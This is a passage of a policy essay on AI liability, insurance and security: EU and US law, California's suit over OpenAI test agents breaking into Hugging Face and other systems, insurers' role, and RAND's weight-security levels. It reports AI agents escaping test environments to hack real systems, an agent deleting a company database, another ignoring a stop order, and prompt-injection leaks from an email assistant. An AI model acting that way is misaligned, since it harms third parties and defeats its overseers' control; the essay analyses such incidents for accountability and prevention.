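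The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question nationally by classifying AI systems as products. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Classifying the email assistant as a product might still not help the company or its customer, because American product liability law also generally excludes purely economic loss. The classification would matter more if a hacked AI system injured someone, for example by changing the dose on a medical pump.

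### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules.

Manufacturers are liable for defects even if they took reasonable care. To decide whether a product is defective, a court considers the safety that people are entitled to expect, including any cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and how the product can change by learning after its sale. A manufacturer that still controls the software can be liable for a harmful update or for failing to supply a necessary security update. If a hacker exploits the defect, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation and can't exclude this liability by contract. The developer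 of a defective model can be liable alongside the vendor that built it into a product.

The directive also makes defects easier to prove. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, when the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant has shown that it is likely. These rules could greatly help someone who can't inspect a model or read its logs, although the manufacturer can try to rebut a presumption.

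However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Property used only for work and data used for professional purposes don't count. A privacy violation or a purely economic loss isn't enough by itself.

| Event | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|
| The assistant leaks customers' records | None for the leak itself, because the data was neither destroyed nor corrupted |
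| An agent deletes a company's database, as at PocketOS | None for the company, because only individuals can claim |
| A defective home assistant deletes someone's family photos | Possible, including the cost of restoring the photos |
| A hacker exploits a defect in an AI medical device and injures a patient | Possible, for the injury |

So neither the company nor the customer who lost $3,000 could claim under the directive, even though it was written partly with cybersecurity in mind. They would have to rely on contract, national negligence law and the GDPR. The directive also excludes free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but this defence would be hard to use for a well-known weakness such as prompt injection.

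A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with some of these claims by making negligence-type claims over AI easier to prove. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a firm's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

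### Agents that break in without instructions

Hacking laws work well against an outsider who writes a malicious email, if anyone can find that person. They work poorly when an agent breaks into a computer on its own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, because they are based on the assumption that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*).

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No OpenAI employee is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not seek CFAA charges over these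 incidents under the current law.

Some people compare the incident with the Morris worm, a program that disabled part of the early internet in 1988. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) notes that Robert Morris, who wrote the worm, was convicted even though he had not meant to cause the damage. But Morris intended the access, since he wrote the worm to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to exploit flaws only inside the test.

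In Anthropic's incidents, according to Techdirt, some agents had been told that everything around them was simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to real systems. The people who ran the tests may have been careless, but they didn't intend a real break-in either.

Some lawyers think this defence will weaken. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could plausibly claim not to have known what its agents might do. After several incidents, he would treat another one as at least "knowing". That is a strong argument for negligence or recklessness, but it is less convincing under the CFAA, because a company can know that an agent might break in somewhere without intending it to enter a particular computer.

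Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose browser assistant can shop on Amazon for its users. On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted an order that had kept the assistant off Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that, in the court's view, the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. ZwillGen, a law firm, adds that the court did not consider an AI agent a person who could form intent under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

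The ruling may protect vendors whose agents follow a user's instructions, but it doesn't settle who is responsible when an agent ignores them. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had no outside user to whom it could attribute the access. The court also limited its decision to the facts of the case. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the court reached the same result under California's broader computer-access law, which also covers a person who causes access.

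Victims can sometimes bring civil claims under the CFAA, but the statute bars suits for negligent software design. Hugging Face could have tried an ordinary negligence claim, and its spending on rebuilding machines might have helped it overcome the economic loss rule. It has chosen not to sue, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have proposed changing the CFAA. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that their bill would make the operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes the tests for each:

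- An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent recklessly cause hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it.

The test for developers is close to negligence, so it would remove much of the difficulty over intent, but it would also let prosecutors bring criminal charges for what may have been carelessness. That is much harsher than making developers pay compensation. The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's support for new AI regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Senator Mark Warner has a separate bill that would make agents act like fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection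 from AI agents, lawmaker says*.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California avoided the problem of intent by suing under other laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes claims under the state's public nuisance law and Unfair Competition Law.

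A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the safe use of a road. California argues that OpenAI endangered everyone who relies on connected computers by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew the models could behave destructively, removed their protections, and used a flawed test environment. California also alleges that OpenAI missed signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack.

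The Unfair Competition Law claim concerns what OpenAI told the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight but broke its own internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. The state can win this claim without proving that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone.

California presents the Hugging Face attack as part of a pattern. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other incidents from the complaint involving the software repository RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Some agents allegedly reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that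 its agents entered their systems.

The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta subpoenaed the company in September and says it replied mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. A separate coalition of 15 states has demanded more information about the same incident, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

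California wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the alleged violations, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation. The penalties would total $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as the violations, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users. California law forbids insurers from paying penalties or restitution in Unfair Competition Law cases that the attorney general brings, so OpenAI would have to pay those itself.

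OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office.

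The case is at an early stage, and the court has not yet ruled on the allegations. Using public nuisance law to regulate technology is also contested. California used it successfully against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against an opioid manufacturer. OpenAI could argue that an attack on one private company didn't interfere with a public right, though the long list of incidents helps California answer that argument. The claim about misleading statements may be easier to prove, because the court can compare OpenAI's promises with its internal records.

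A victory for California could make labs test their models more carefully, but the suit doesn't seek compensation for Hugging Face.

### Who could have prevented the breach most cheaply?

One common way to choose a liability rule is to place the cost on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply. Several parties could have helped prevent the harm from the malicious email.

| Party | Possible precaution | Advantage or limit |
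|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist injected instructions | Helps every customer, but doesn't stop every attack |
| Vendor | Require approval by default before the assistant sends files to an outsider | One design protects all the vendor's customers |
| Company | Keep customer records out of the assistant's reach | The company knows which files are sensitive, but may not understand the attack |
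| Customer | None | She didn't choose the assistant or its settings |

If the vendor had 1,000 customers and could add the approval step for $500,000, the step would cost $500 per customer, plus the time employees spend on approvals. That is probably cheaper than having each company design its own protection. But if the company switched off the approval step and gave the assistant access to every file, the company should bear more of the loss. Under a 12-month liability cap, the vendor owes at most $60,000 even if its design was the main cause of the loss.

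In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, so Hugging Face could not simply have installed an existing fix. OpenAI controlled the models and the test, so it was in a much better position to prevent the attack.

### Strict liability and uninsurable risk

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. This gives a company a reason to consider precautions that a court might overlook, including not running a dangerous test. Victims also don't have to prove what went wrong inside a company whose records they can't see.

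Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts should apply strict liability to the development and deployment of advanced AI. He is more concerned about uninsurable risk, meaning harm too great for any developer or insurer to pay for. Ordinary damages can't deter such harm, because a company can't pay more once it is bankrupt, and a large enough catastrophe might leave no working courts to award damages.

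Weil therefore proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one. Suppose a test that caused a modest loss also carried a one-in-10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster is $10 million, which a court could add to the victim's compensation. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance so they could pay these larger awards.

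This proposal suits the Hugging Face attack better than the leaked email file. The leak caused a $2 million loss, which an ordinary insurance policy could cover, and it gives little evidence about the risk of catastrophe. Making the vendor strictly liable for the leak could also weaken the company's incentive to limit access, unless the court reduced the award for the company's own carelessness. Strict liability seems more reasonable for the attack by OpenAI's agents, because Hugging Face had no part in the test.

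Courts would struggle to calculate the extra damages, because nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. If a victim lost only $500,000, an extra $10 million would be 20 times the compensation. The proposal also depends on victims suing, which Hugging Face was unwilling to do.

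### Negligence standards and safe harbours

Another approach keeps the negligence rule but defines reasonable care through published standards, which would make lawsuits more predictable. For an AI email assistant, a standard could require limited permissions, detailed logs and approval before files leave the company. A court could presume that a vendor was careless if it had ignored the standard.

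But standards become outdated, and an industry may write weak ones for itself. American courts have long held that following an industry's usual practice doesn't always amount to reasonable care. That rule would help here, because a vendor might meet an old standard by installing a filter that attackers already know how to beat.

A safe harbour goes further by protecting firms that meet specified conditions from some claims. A 2018 Ohio law lets a business defend itself against certain data-breach claims by showing that its security programme follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The proposed federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their products if the developers published certain technical information.

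Supporters hope that safe harbours will reward firms for taking precautions and reduce the fear of unlimited lawsuits. Critics worry that victims will bear losses that a company could have prevented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that he opposed the "liability exemption" he said AI labs were requesting, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

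In the malicious email example, a safe harbour would be useful only if it required the precautions that could have stopped the leak. Publishing a description of the model wouldn't have kept customer records out of the assistant's reach. A vendor that required approval by default and tested its product against adaptive attackers would have a much better claim to protection. Even then, a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care seems better than full immunity, because the customer could still win by showing that the vendor knew of a specific flaw and didn't fix it.

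## Does insurance make AI systems more secure?

A liability insurer loses money when a company it covers has to pay for a breach it caused, so some researchers hope that insurers will act as private regulators, checking AI systems and rewarding companies whose systems are safer. Others point out that the US government had the same hope for cyber insurance in 2012, and that it mostly went unfulfilled.

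### How insurance could improve security

The argument that insurance makes AI systems more secure starts with liability. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comment on a state report that recommended insurance for AI. They argue that insurance probably won't work without liability, because companies have little reason to insure against harm they never have to pay for. Companies do have reason to insure against their own losses, such as a deleted database, even without liability.

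Companies that are liable for breaches buy insurance. One company may have a serious breach once in 20 years, but an insurer with thousands of customers sees claims for many every year. It can compare the companies that had breaches with those that didn't, and learn which precautions work. It can then charge less to companies that take those precautions, or refuse to cover companies that don't.

This has to outweigh moral hazard. In the earlier pricing example, a company has a 4% chance of a claim each year, and having a person approve the email assistant's outgoing messages cuts that to 2%. Suppose the approvals cost $12,000 a year in staff time.

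| The company's insurance | Yearly saving from approvals | Worth $12,000? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $13,600 | Yes |
| A policy with a fixed premium | $6,900 | No |
| A policy whose premium falls with the risk | $22,310 | Yes |

Without insurance, the approvals save the company half of its expected loss of $27,200. With insurance at a fixed premium, the company saves only on the deductible and on losses above the limit, so it would do better to drop the approvals. If the insurer also halves the premium because of the approvals, the company saves another $15,410. The same policy can therefore weaken or strengthen security, depending on whether the insurer knows about the approvals and sets the premium accordingly.

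In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) says insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, but the paper covers failures as well as successes.

### Fires, anaesthesia, cars and reactors

Supporters rely heavily on precedents from other industries. In 1894, when electrical equipment was a new fire hazard, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test it. Insurers and retailers came to expect the UL mark, and building codes later required certified products. In 1996, UL introduced a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code required the device from 1999. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000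 in 2019. Insurers deserve only part of the credit, because they no longer fund UL, the code had the force of law, and people replaced a lot of old wiring in those years.

Safety improved more in anaesthesia. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling confidential claims files to find out what had gone wrong. The society turned the findings into recommended practices, and insurers gave discounts to doctors who followed them. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. The share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. New devices for monitoring breathing and blood oxygen also spread during those decades, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the claims project.

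Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover was 27% lower in cars from 2010–2016 than in cars from 1995–1999, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of that to design changes that the ratings prompted. This is better evidence of insurers' effect on safety than the 90% fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century, much of which came from seat belts, safer roads and emergency medicine. The ratings worked mainly by giving manufacturers a score to compete on, so insurers didn't have to price each driver's precautions.

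After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. Their mutual insurer supported the institute with premium discounts, and serious incidents such as partial core melts became much rarer. But the federal regulator also tightened its rules after the accident, and every operator stood to lose an expensive reactor in a serious accident.

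These are some of the best cases, and insurance has worked less well in others. According to Trout, insurers that cover directors and officers have often done little to prevent corporate misconduct. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have concentrated on teaching them how to avoid lawsuits. Car insurance has a mixed record. A 2004 study found strong evidence that it makes drivers less careful, while a more recent one found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. Monitoring seems to account for much of the difference, which is a problem if insurers can't see how a company uses AI.

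### What went wrong with cyber insurance

In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the cyber insurance market. The department expected insurers to work out which security measures prevented breaches, give discounts for using those measures, and update their requirements every year, much faster than Congress could pass a law. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who specialises in insurance, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) that the market grew but did little to improve security, and that AI insurance will probably do the same.

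Insurers struggled to learn which precautions work. Companies kept most incidents secret unless a law made them report a breach of personal data. Attackers also changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers didn't foresee the surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020, and responded by doubling or tripling many customers' premiums.

Even insurers' own claims files often lacked the most useful fact, which protections the company had when it was attacked. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers supply lawyers to oversee the investigation after an incident. Those lawyers sometimes don't want the findings written down or shared, because a plaintiff could use them in court against the customer. This keeps the insurer from learning how to prevent future breaches.

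Insurers have also found it hard to check a customer's security. Most rely on long questionnaires, which can miss important details. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone) even if a few old accounts don't have it turned on. More thorough assessments cost money, and brokers and clients press insurers to keep assessments light. An insurer that insists on a thorough assessment may lose the customer to a competitor that doesn't.

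Most insurers therefore set premiums mainly by revenue and industry. That can be enough to keep an insurer solvent, but it means better security hardly changes the premium for most customers, as in the second row of the table above.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect these problems to be worse for AI, because experts agree even less about which safeguards work and few insurers employ people who can test a model. They make an exception for risks such as crashes of self-driving cars, which are frequent and hard to hide. Cases where an AI agent sends a file to the wrong person are harder to detect and count.

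### Did cyber insurers improve security at all?

Multi-factor authentication is the usual counterexample. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous cyber insurers with helping to make it standard. Trout and colleagues include it among the minimum controls that insurers came to agree on, and note that insurers also give discounts for good backups. Both measures suit insurers because they work against many kinds of attack and an insurer can describe them in a sentence.

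But insurers probably weren't the only cause. Large software firms also pushed their customers to use multi-factor authentication, and companies that saw competitors lose files to ransomware had reason to make backups even if no insurer required them. Measuring the insurers' contribution would require comparing insured companies with similar uninsured ones. The timing also weakens the argument that insurance improves security. Trout and colleagues think insurers could have lessened the ransomware surge by agreeing on minimum controls earlier, which suggests that competition delayed the requirements until losses forced insurers to impose them.

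In one survey's rough comparison, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured German businesses and by about 250% across the German economy. If both had started at the same level, the insured businesses would have ended up with about half the losses. Insurers may have made their customers safer, but careful businesses may also be more likely to buy insurance or to qualify for it.

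The same doubt applies to the large differences in loss ratios between cyber insurers. Trout and colleagues argue that the best insurers both choose safer customers and help them prevent losses. Only the help improves security, because an insurer that turns away a careless company reduces its own claims without making the company any more careful.

Insurance may even attract crime. A ransomware gang that knows its victim is insured can demand more and expect payment. Trout compares this to kidnap insurance, and anecdotal evidence suggests that banning such insurance reduced kidnappings. Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to take on AI risk, acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers reduce harm. Insurers seem to have helped spread a few basic precautions, somewhat late, but there is little evidence that they did much more.

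### How supporters respond

Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that insurers don't need to price every precaution. They can refuse to cover a company that lacks an important one, as many did with multi-factor authentication. An insurer could require certain protections against prompt injection in the same way. This answers the pricing problem well, but the insurer still has to know which protections work and check that the customer has them.

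Trout also argues that crude prices are better than none. If an insurer charges more to companies that use AI more, or use it in riskier industries, some will use it less. This changes how much companies use AI, which economists call their activity level, rather than how carefully they use it. It could reduce the total number of incidents, but it wouldn't make the systems still in use more secure.

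Trout also thinks cyber insurers have priced their total risk fairly well. In 2017, the NotPetya malware caused about $3 billion of insured losses, but American cyber insurers spent only 32.4% of their premiums on claims. Trout concedes that this is weak evidence that they can tell a safe customer from a risky one. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that insurers can stay solvent, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they first appear to.

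Trout and colleagues accept much of the criticism of cyber insurance. They blame competition, since each insurer kept its data to itself and feared losing customers if it demanded more of them. Their more ambitious proposal is for insurers to build shared tools for AI from the start. Some of these tools already exist for cyber insurance, but far fewer existed for AI when Trout and colleagues wrote in July 2026.

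| Tool | Cyber insurance | AI insurance, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions of cover | Common minimum controls | Some insurers ask about AI, but there is no agreed minimum |
| Pooled claims data | Major insurers have shared data through CyberAcuView since 2021 | A proposal, though some brokers have begun sharing data |
| Shared standards | Widely used lists of security controls | Four main standards, only one of which requires set test scores |
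| Direct testing | Automated scans and penetration tests | Available, but not routine |
| Data from technology providers | Partnerships with some cloud companies | A proposal |

AIUC-1, which Trout's employer owns, is the only standard that requires specific test scores. CSIS is also more pessimistic about cyber insurance. It notes that the market took roughly 20 years to mature and that insurers still cannot verify what customers claim about their controls.

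Trout and colleagues believe that insurers will share AI data more readily than cyber data, because AI changes so fast that private data loses its value within months, and because figures such as how often a model invents facts don't help attackers. The second reason is weaker for security data, since a record of which hidden instructions fooled which agent would be useful to both insurers and attackers.

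Competition could also undermine any new requirement, so Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to set minimum requirements for the insurers they support. This could work because cyber insurers depend heavily on reinsurance. But reinsurers compete too, and a 2025 report by the broker Aon, cited by Trout, describes the cyber market as buyer-friendly, so this is a bad time to ask customers for more.

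### Companies that use AI

The hopeful argument is easier to make for deployers than for developers of the largest models, because there are many deployers and some use AI in similar ways. Suppose an insurer covers 2,000 companies with similar email assistants. At half of them, a person approves outgoing messages, and each company has a 2% chance of a claim each year. The other half send messages without approval, and each has a 4% chance. The insurer would expect 20 claims a year from the first group and 40 from the second. Random variation would typically change that difference by only about eight claims, so a gap of 20 is unlikely to be luck.

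With 200 companies, the insurer would expect two claims from one group and four from the other, so it could learn almost nothing from a single year. Ten insurers of that size could get the clearer result by pooling their data, if they all recorded which companies used approvals. They would still have to wait a year for the claims, and by then many of the companies would be using a different model.

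Red-team tests are faster, but Trout notes that insurers put much less effort into small policies because each brings in too little money to pay for individual attention. A small company is more likely to get a standard list of requirements than a visit from an engineer. If the insurer has tested the vendor's product, it could offer better terms to all customers who use the recommended settings.

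### Companies that develop the largest models

Only a few companies develop frontier models, the most capable ones available, so an insurer can't learn much by comparing their claims and would have to inspect each company individually. American Nuclear Insurers already works this way. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on the results. Trout reports that insurance insiders say policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones, so a large policy for an AI developer could pay for this kind of work.

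But the largest developers may not need an outside insurer. Google and Microsoft already have captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover, and Trout expects them to use these if they can. A captive is unlikely to tell its parent to delay a profitable model. According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims, and Anthropic is reportedly using some of its own funds for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

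The price may not influence developers much either. Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic risk for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit, and that cover much above $500 million probably wouldn't be available. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year, which is very little for companies in an industry projected to spend some $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. An insurer would have more influence if it could refuse to cover a dangerous test and the developer couldn't run the test without cover. Trout therefore wants a law that requires frontier developers to buy cover for certain catastrophes and bars them from using captives.

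Trout expects insurers to be most useful for rare, severe accidents that harm people who aren't the developer's customers. Unlike customers, these people can't put pressure on the developer by leaving. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was an accident of this type, though its known costs were modest. It also shows that insurers may have little effect when victims don't sue. Hugging Face chose not to, so a liability insurer would have had no claim from it to pay and little reason to demand safer tests.

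### When each side is right

Insurers are most likely to improve security when they can easily verify a precaution and it keeps working even if attackers change their methods. One example is a recent backup stored separately from the live data, which PocketOS lacked. An insurer could ask for proof that a customer had recently restored its data from such a backup. Narrow permissions for an AI agent are also fairly easy to check, although the customer can change them the next day.

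A filter for prompt injection is a much worse candidate, because persistent attackers get past most filters, as the tests by Nasr and colleagues showed. An insurer could easily require a filter, and every customer could truthfully say it had one, but the requirement would give companies a certificate without much protection. Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism would then apply in full. The same is true of any safeguard that experts haven't tested against attackers who adapt.

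The law also affects which side is right. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by what others in its industry do. Trout points out that an insurer covering most of an industry might therefore prefer modest standards, because a better safeguard at one customer could make all the others look careless. Modest standards would help the worst companies catch up, but might discourage the best from going further. Strict liability removes this problem and makes it less useful to hide what went wrong, since the company has to pay either way. But the ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* summarises an argument by the law professor Mark Geistfeld that expanding liability would make it substantially more expensive to compensate victims through insurance. If premiums rise too far, some companies will go without cover, and no insurer will be checking their systems.

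## Should AI systems be treated as security-critical assets?

A security-critical asset is something whose theft, corruption or loss would do serious harm. Its owner keeps it on a list, makes a named person responsible for it and gives it special protection. A bank's payment system is a familiar example. People who want AI systems treated this way may mean three different things:

- A deployer should manage an AI system as carefully as the most sensitive systems it can reach.
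- A developer should guard its model weights, the numbers learned in training, as a high-value secret.
- A government should designate the most capable models, or the data centres that run them, as critical infrastructure.

A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, the company with the email assistant holds no model weights, and guarding weights perfectly wouldn't stop the assistant from leaking a contract.

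### What a deployer would do differently

Some companies don't know which AI systems they run. On 30 April 2026, the Australian regulator APRA wrote to the banks, insurers and other financial firms it supervises. According to *Underwriting the state*, an essay by a former Australian official, the letter criticised firms for deploying AI without keeping an inventory of it, leaving its ownership unclear, monitoring it poorly and having almost no process for retiring it. Less closely regulated companies probably do no better.

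An inventory entry for the email assistant would name its vendor, the files and mailboxes it can open, and the person responsible for it. When attackers stole access tokens from the sales chatbot Drift, a company with such an inventory could have checked at once whether it had connected Drift to its customer records. The responsible person approves changes and receives warnings, so early signs of trouble, like those OpenAI overlooked before the Hugging Face attack, reach someone who can act on them.

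The assistant would also get its own account instead of using the clerk's. The company could then tell from the logs which of them sent a message, and could cut off the assistant without locking out the clerk. The account would let the assistant read suppliers' emails and draft replies, but not open the customer file or delete anything. The company should store the logs where the assistant can't change them.

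A record of components lists the model version, standing instructions, software packages and connected tools. It helps when a component turns out to be malicious, as in the package attack of March 2026. But a vendor can make the record wrong. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, secretly forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic in ten days, most of them to its Claude Opus models. One user's requests contained working passwords or keys for several large companies. The record would have listed Kimi, even though the data went to a different company in another country.

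To shut down an agent, a company should revoke its credentials, because the agent may ignore an order to stop, as Replit's coding agent did. The company should also practise restoring data from a backup the agent can't reach, and working without the model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all customers after a US government order, and Fable stayed off for more than two weeks. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider how deeply they had built such models into their tools and how they would keep operating without the models.

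Most of the cost is staff time. The table gives invented figures for the email assistant, at $100 an hour.

| Measure | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry and named owner | $800 | $400 |
| Separate account and narrow permissions | $4,000 | $1,200 |
| Record of components | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Logs, including storage and monthly review | $6,000 | $3,600 |
| Shutdown and recovery tests | $3,000 | $1,600 |
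| Total | $15,000 | $8,000 |

In the earlier pricing example, denying the assistant access to the most sensitive files cut the expected loss by $19,200 a year. That saving would cover these costs and leave $4,200 in the first year and $11,200 in each later year to pay for the extra work of handling those files without the assistant.

The same programme would be a waste of money for a chatbot that can read only published help pages. Many deployments are closer to that chatbot than to the email assistant, so critics are right that companies shouldn't treat every AI system as critical. It is better to classify systems by what they can access. But a company has to list its AI systems before it can tell which ones are harmless, so it makes sense to give each one an inventory entry and an owner. The owner should review the classification whenever the system gets new access.

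### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

A developer can't revoke stolen model weights the way a company can change a stolen password or cancel a stolen token. Weights are files, and a thief's copy works as well as the original. The thief can run it on private computers, where the developer can't switch it off, update it or see what it does. The thief can also train the copy to ignore its safety rules and pass it on to others. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, contrasts weight theft with manipulating a model through its prompts, which may cause unsafe behaviour for a while but doesn't give the attacker an unrestricted copy.

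Running a stolen model also costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4. It estimates that running such a model costs less than $0.005 per thousand tokens, so a thief could generate a billion tokens for under $5,000. The thief would still need suitable computers and would have to know or work out the model's architecture.

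When someone steals a model's weights, the developer bears only part of the harm. It loses its lead over competitors, but if the thief uses the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer. A developer that considers only its own losses will therefore spend too little on security. Insurance might pay for the investigation and some lost income, but it can't make the weights secret again.

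Large model files take longer to steal, which helps the defender. If a model takes up two terabytes and the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying it takes about 23 days. At 100 megabytes per second, it takes less than six hours. Some of the experts RAND consulted considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought the limits would fail to stop thieves and would seriously disrupt legitimate work.

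Developers can't protect everything valuable by securing a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that an engineer can reveal some training techniques in a brief conversation, and that others appear in code, documents and experiments. Securing the weights stops a thief from running the finished model, but a competitor who learns the techniques may be able to build a similar one.

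### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and criminals who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs |
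| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Access only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

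The measures are a rough guide. RAND says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. They also disagreed about whether developers must give no more than a few dozen people access to the weights.

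A strong defence in one area doesn't make up for a weak one in another. If a researcher leaves an extra copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief can ignore the guards and encryption around the main copy.

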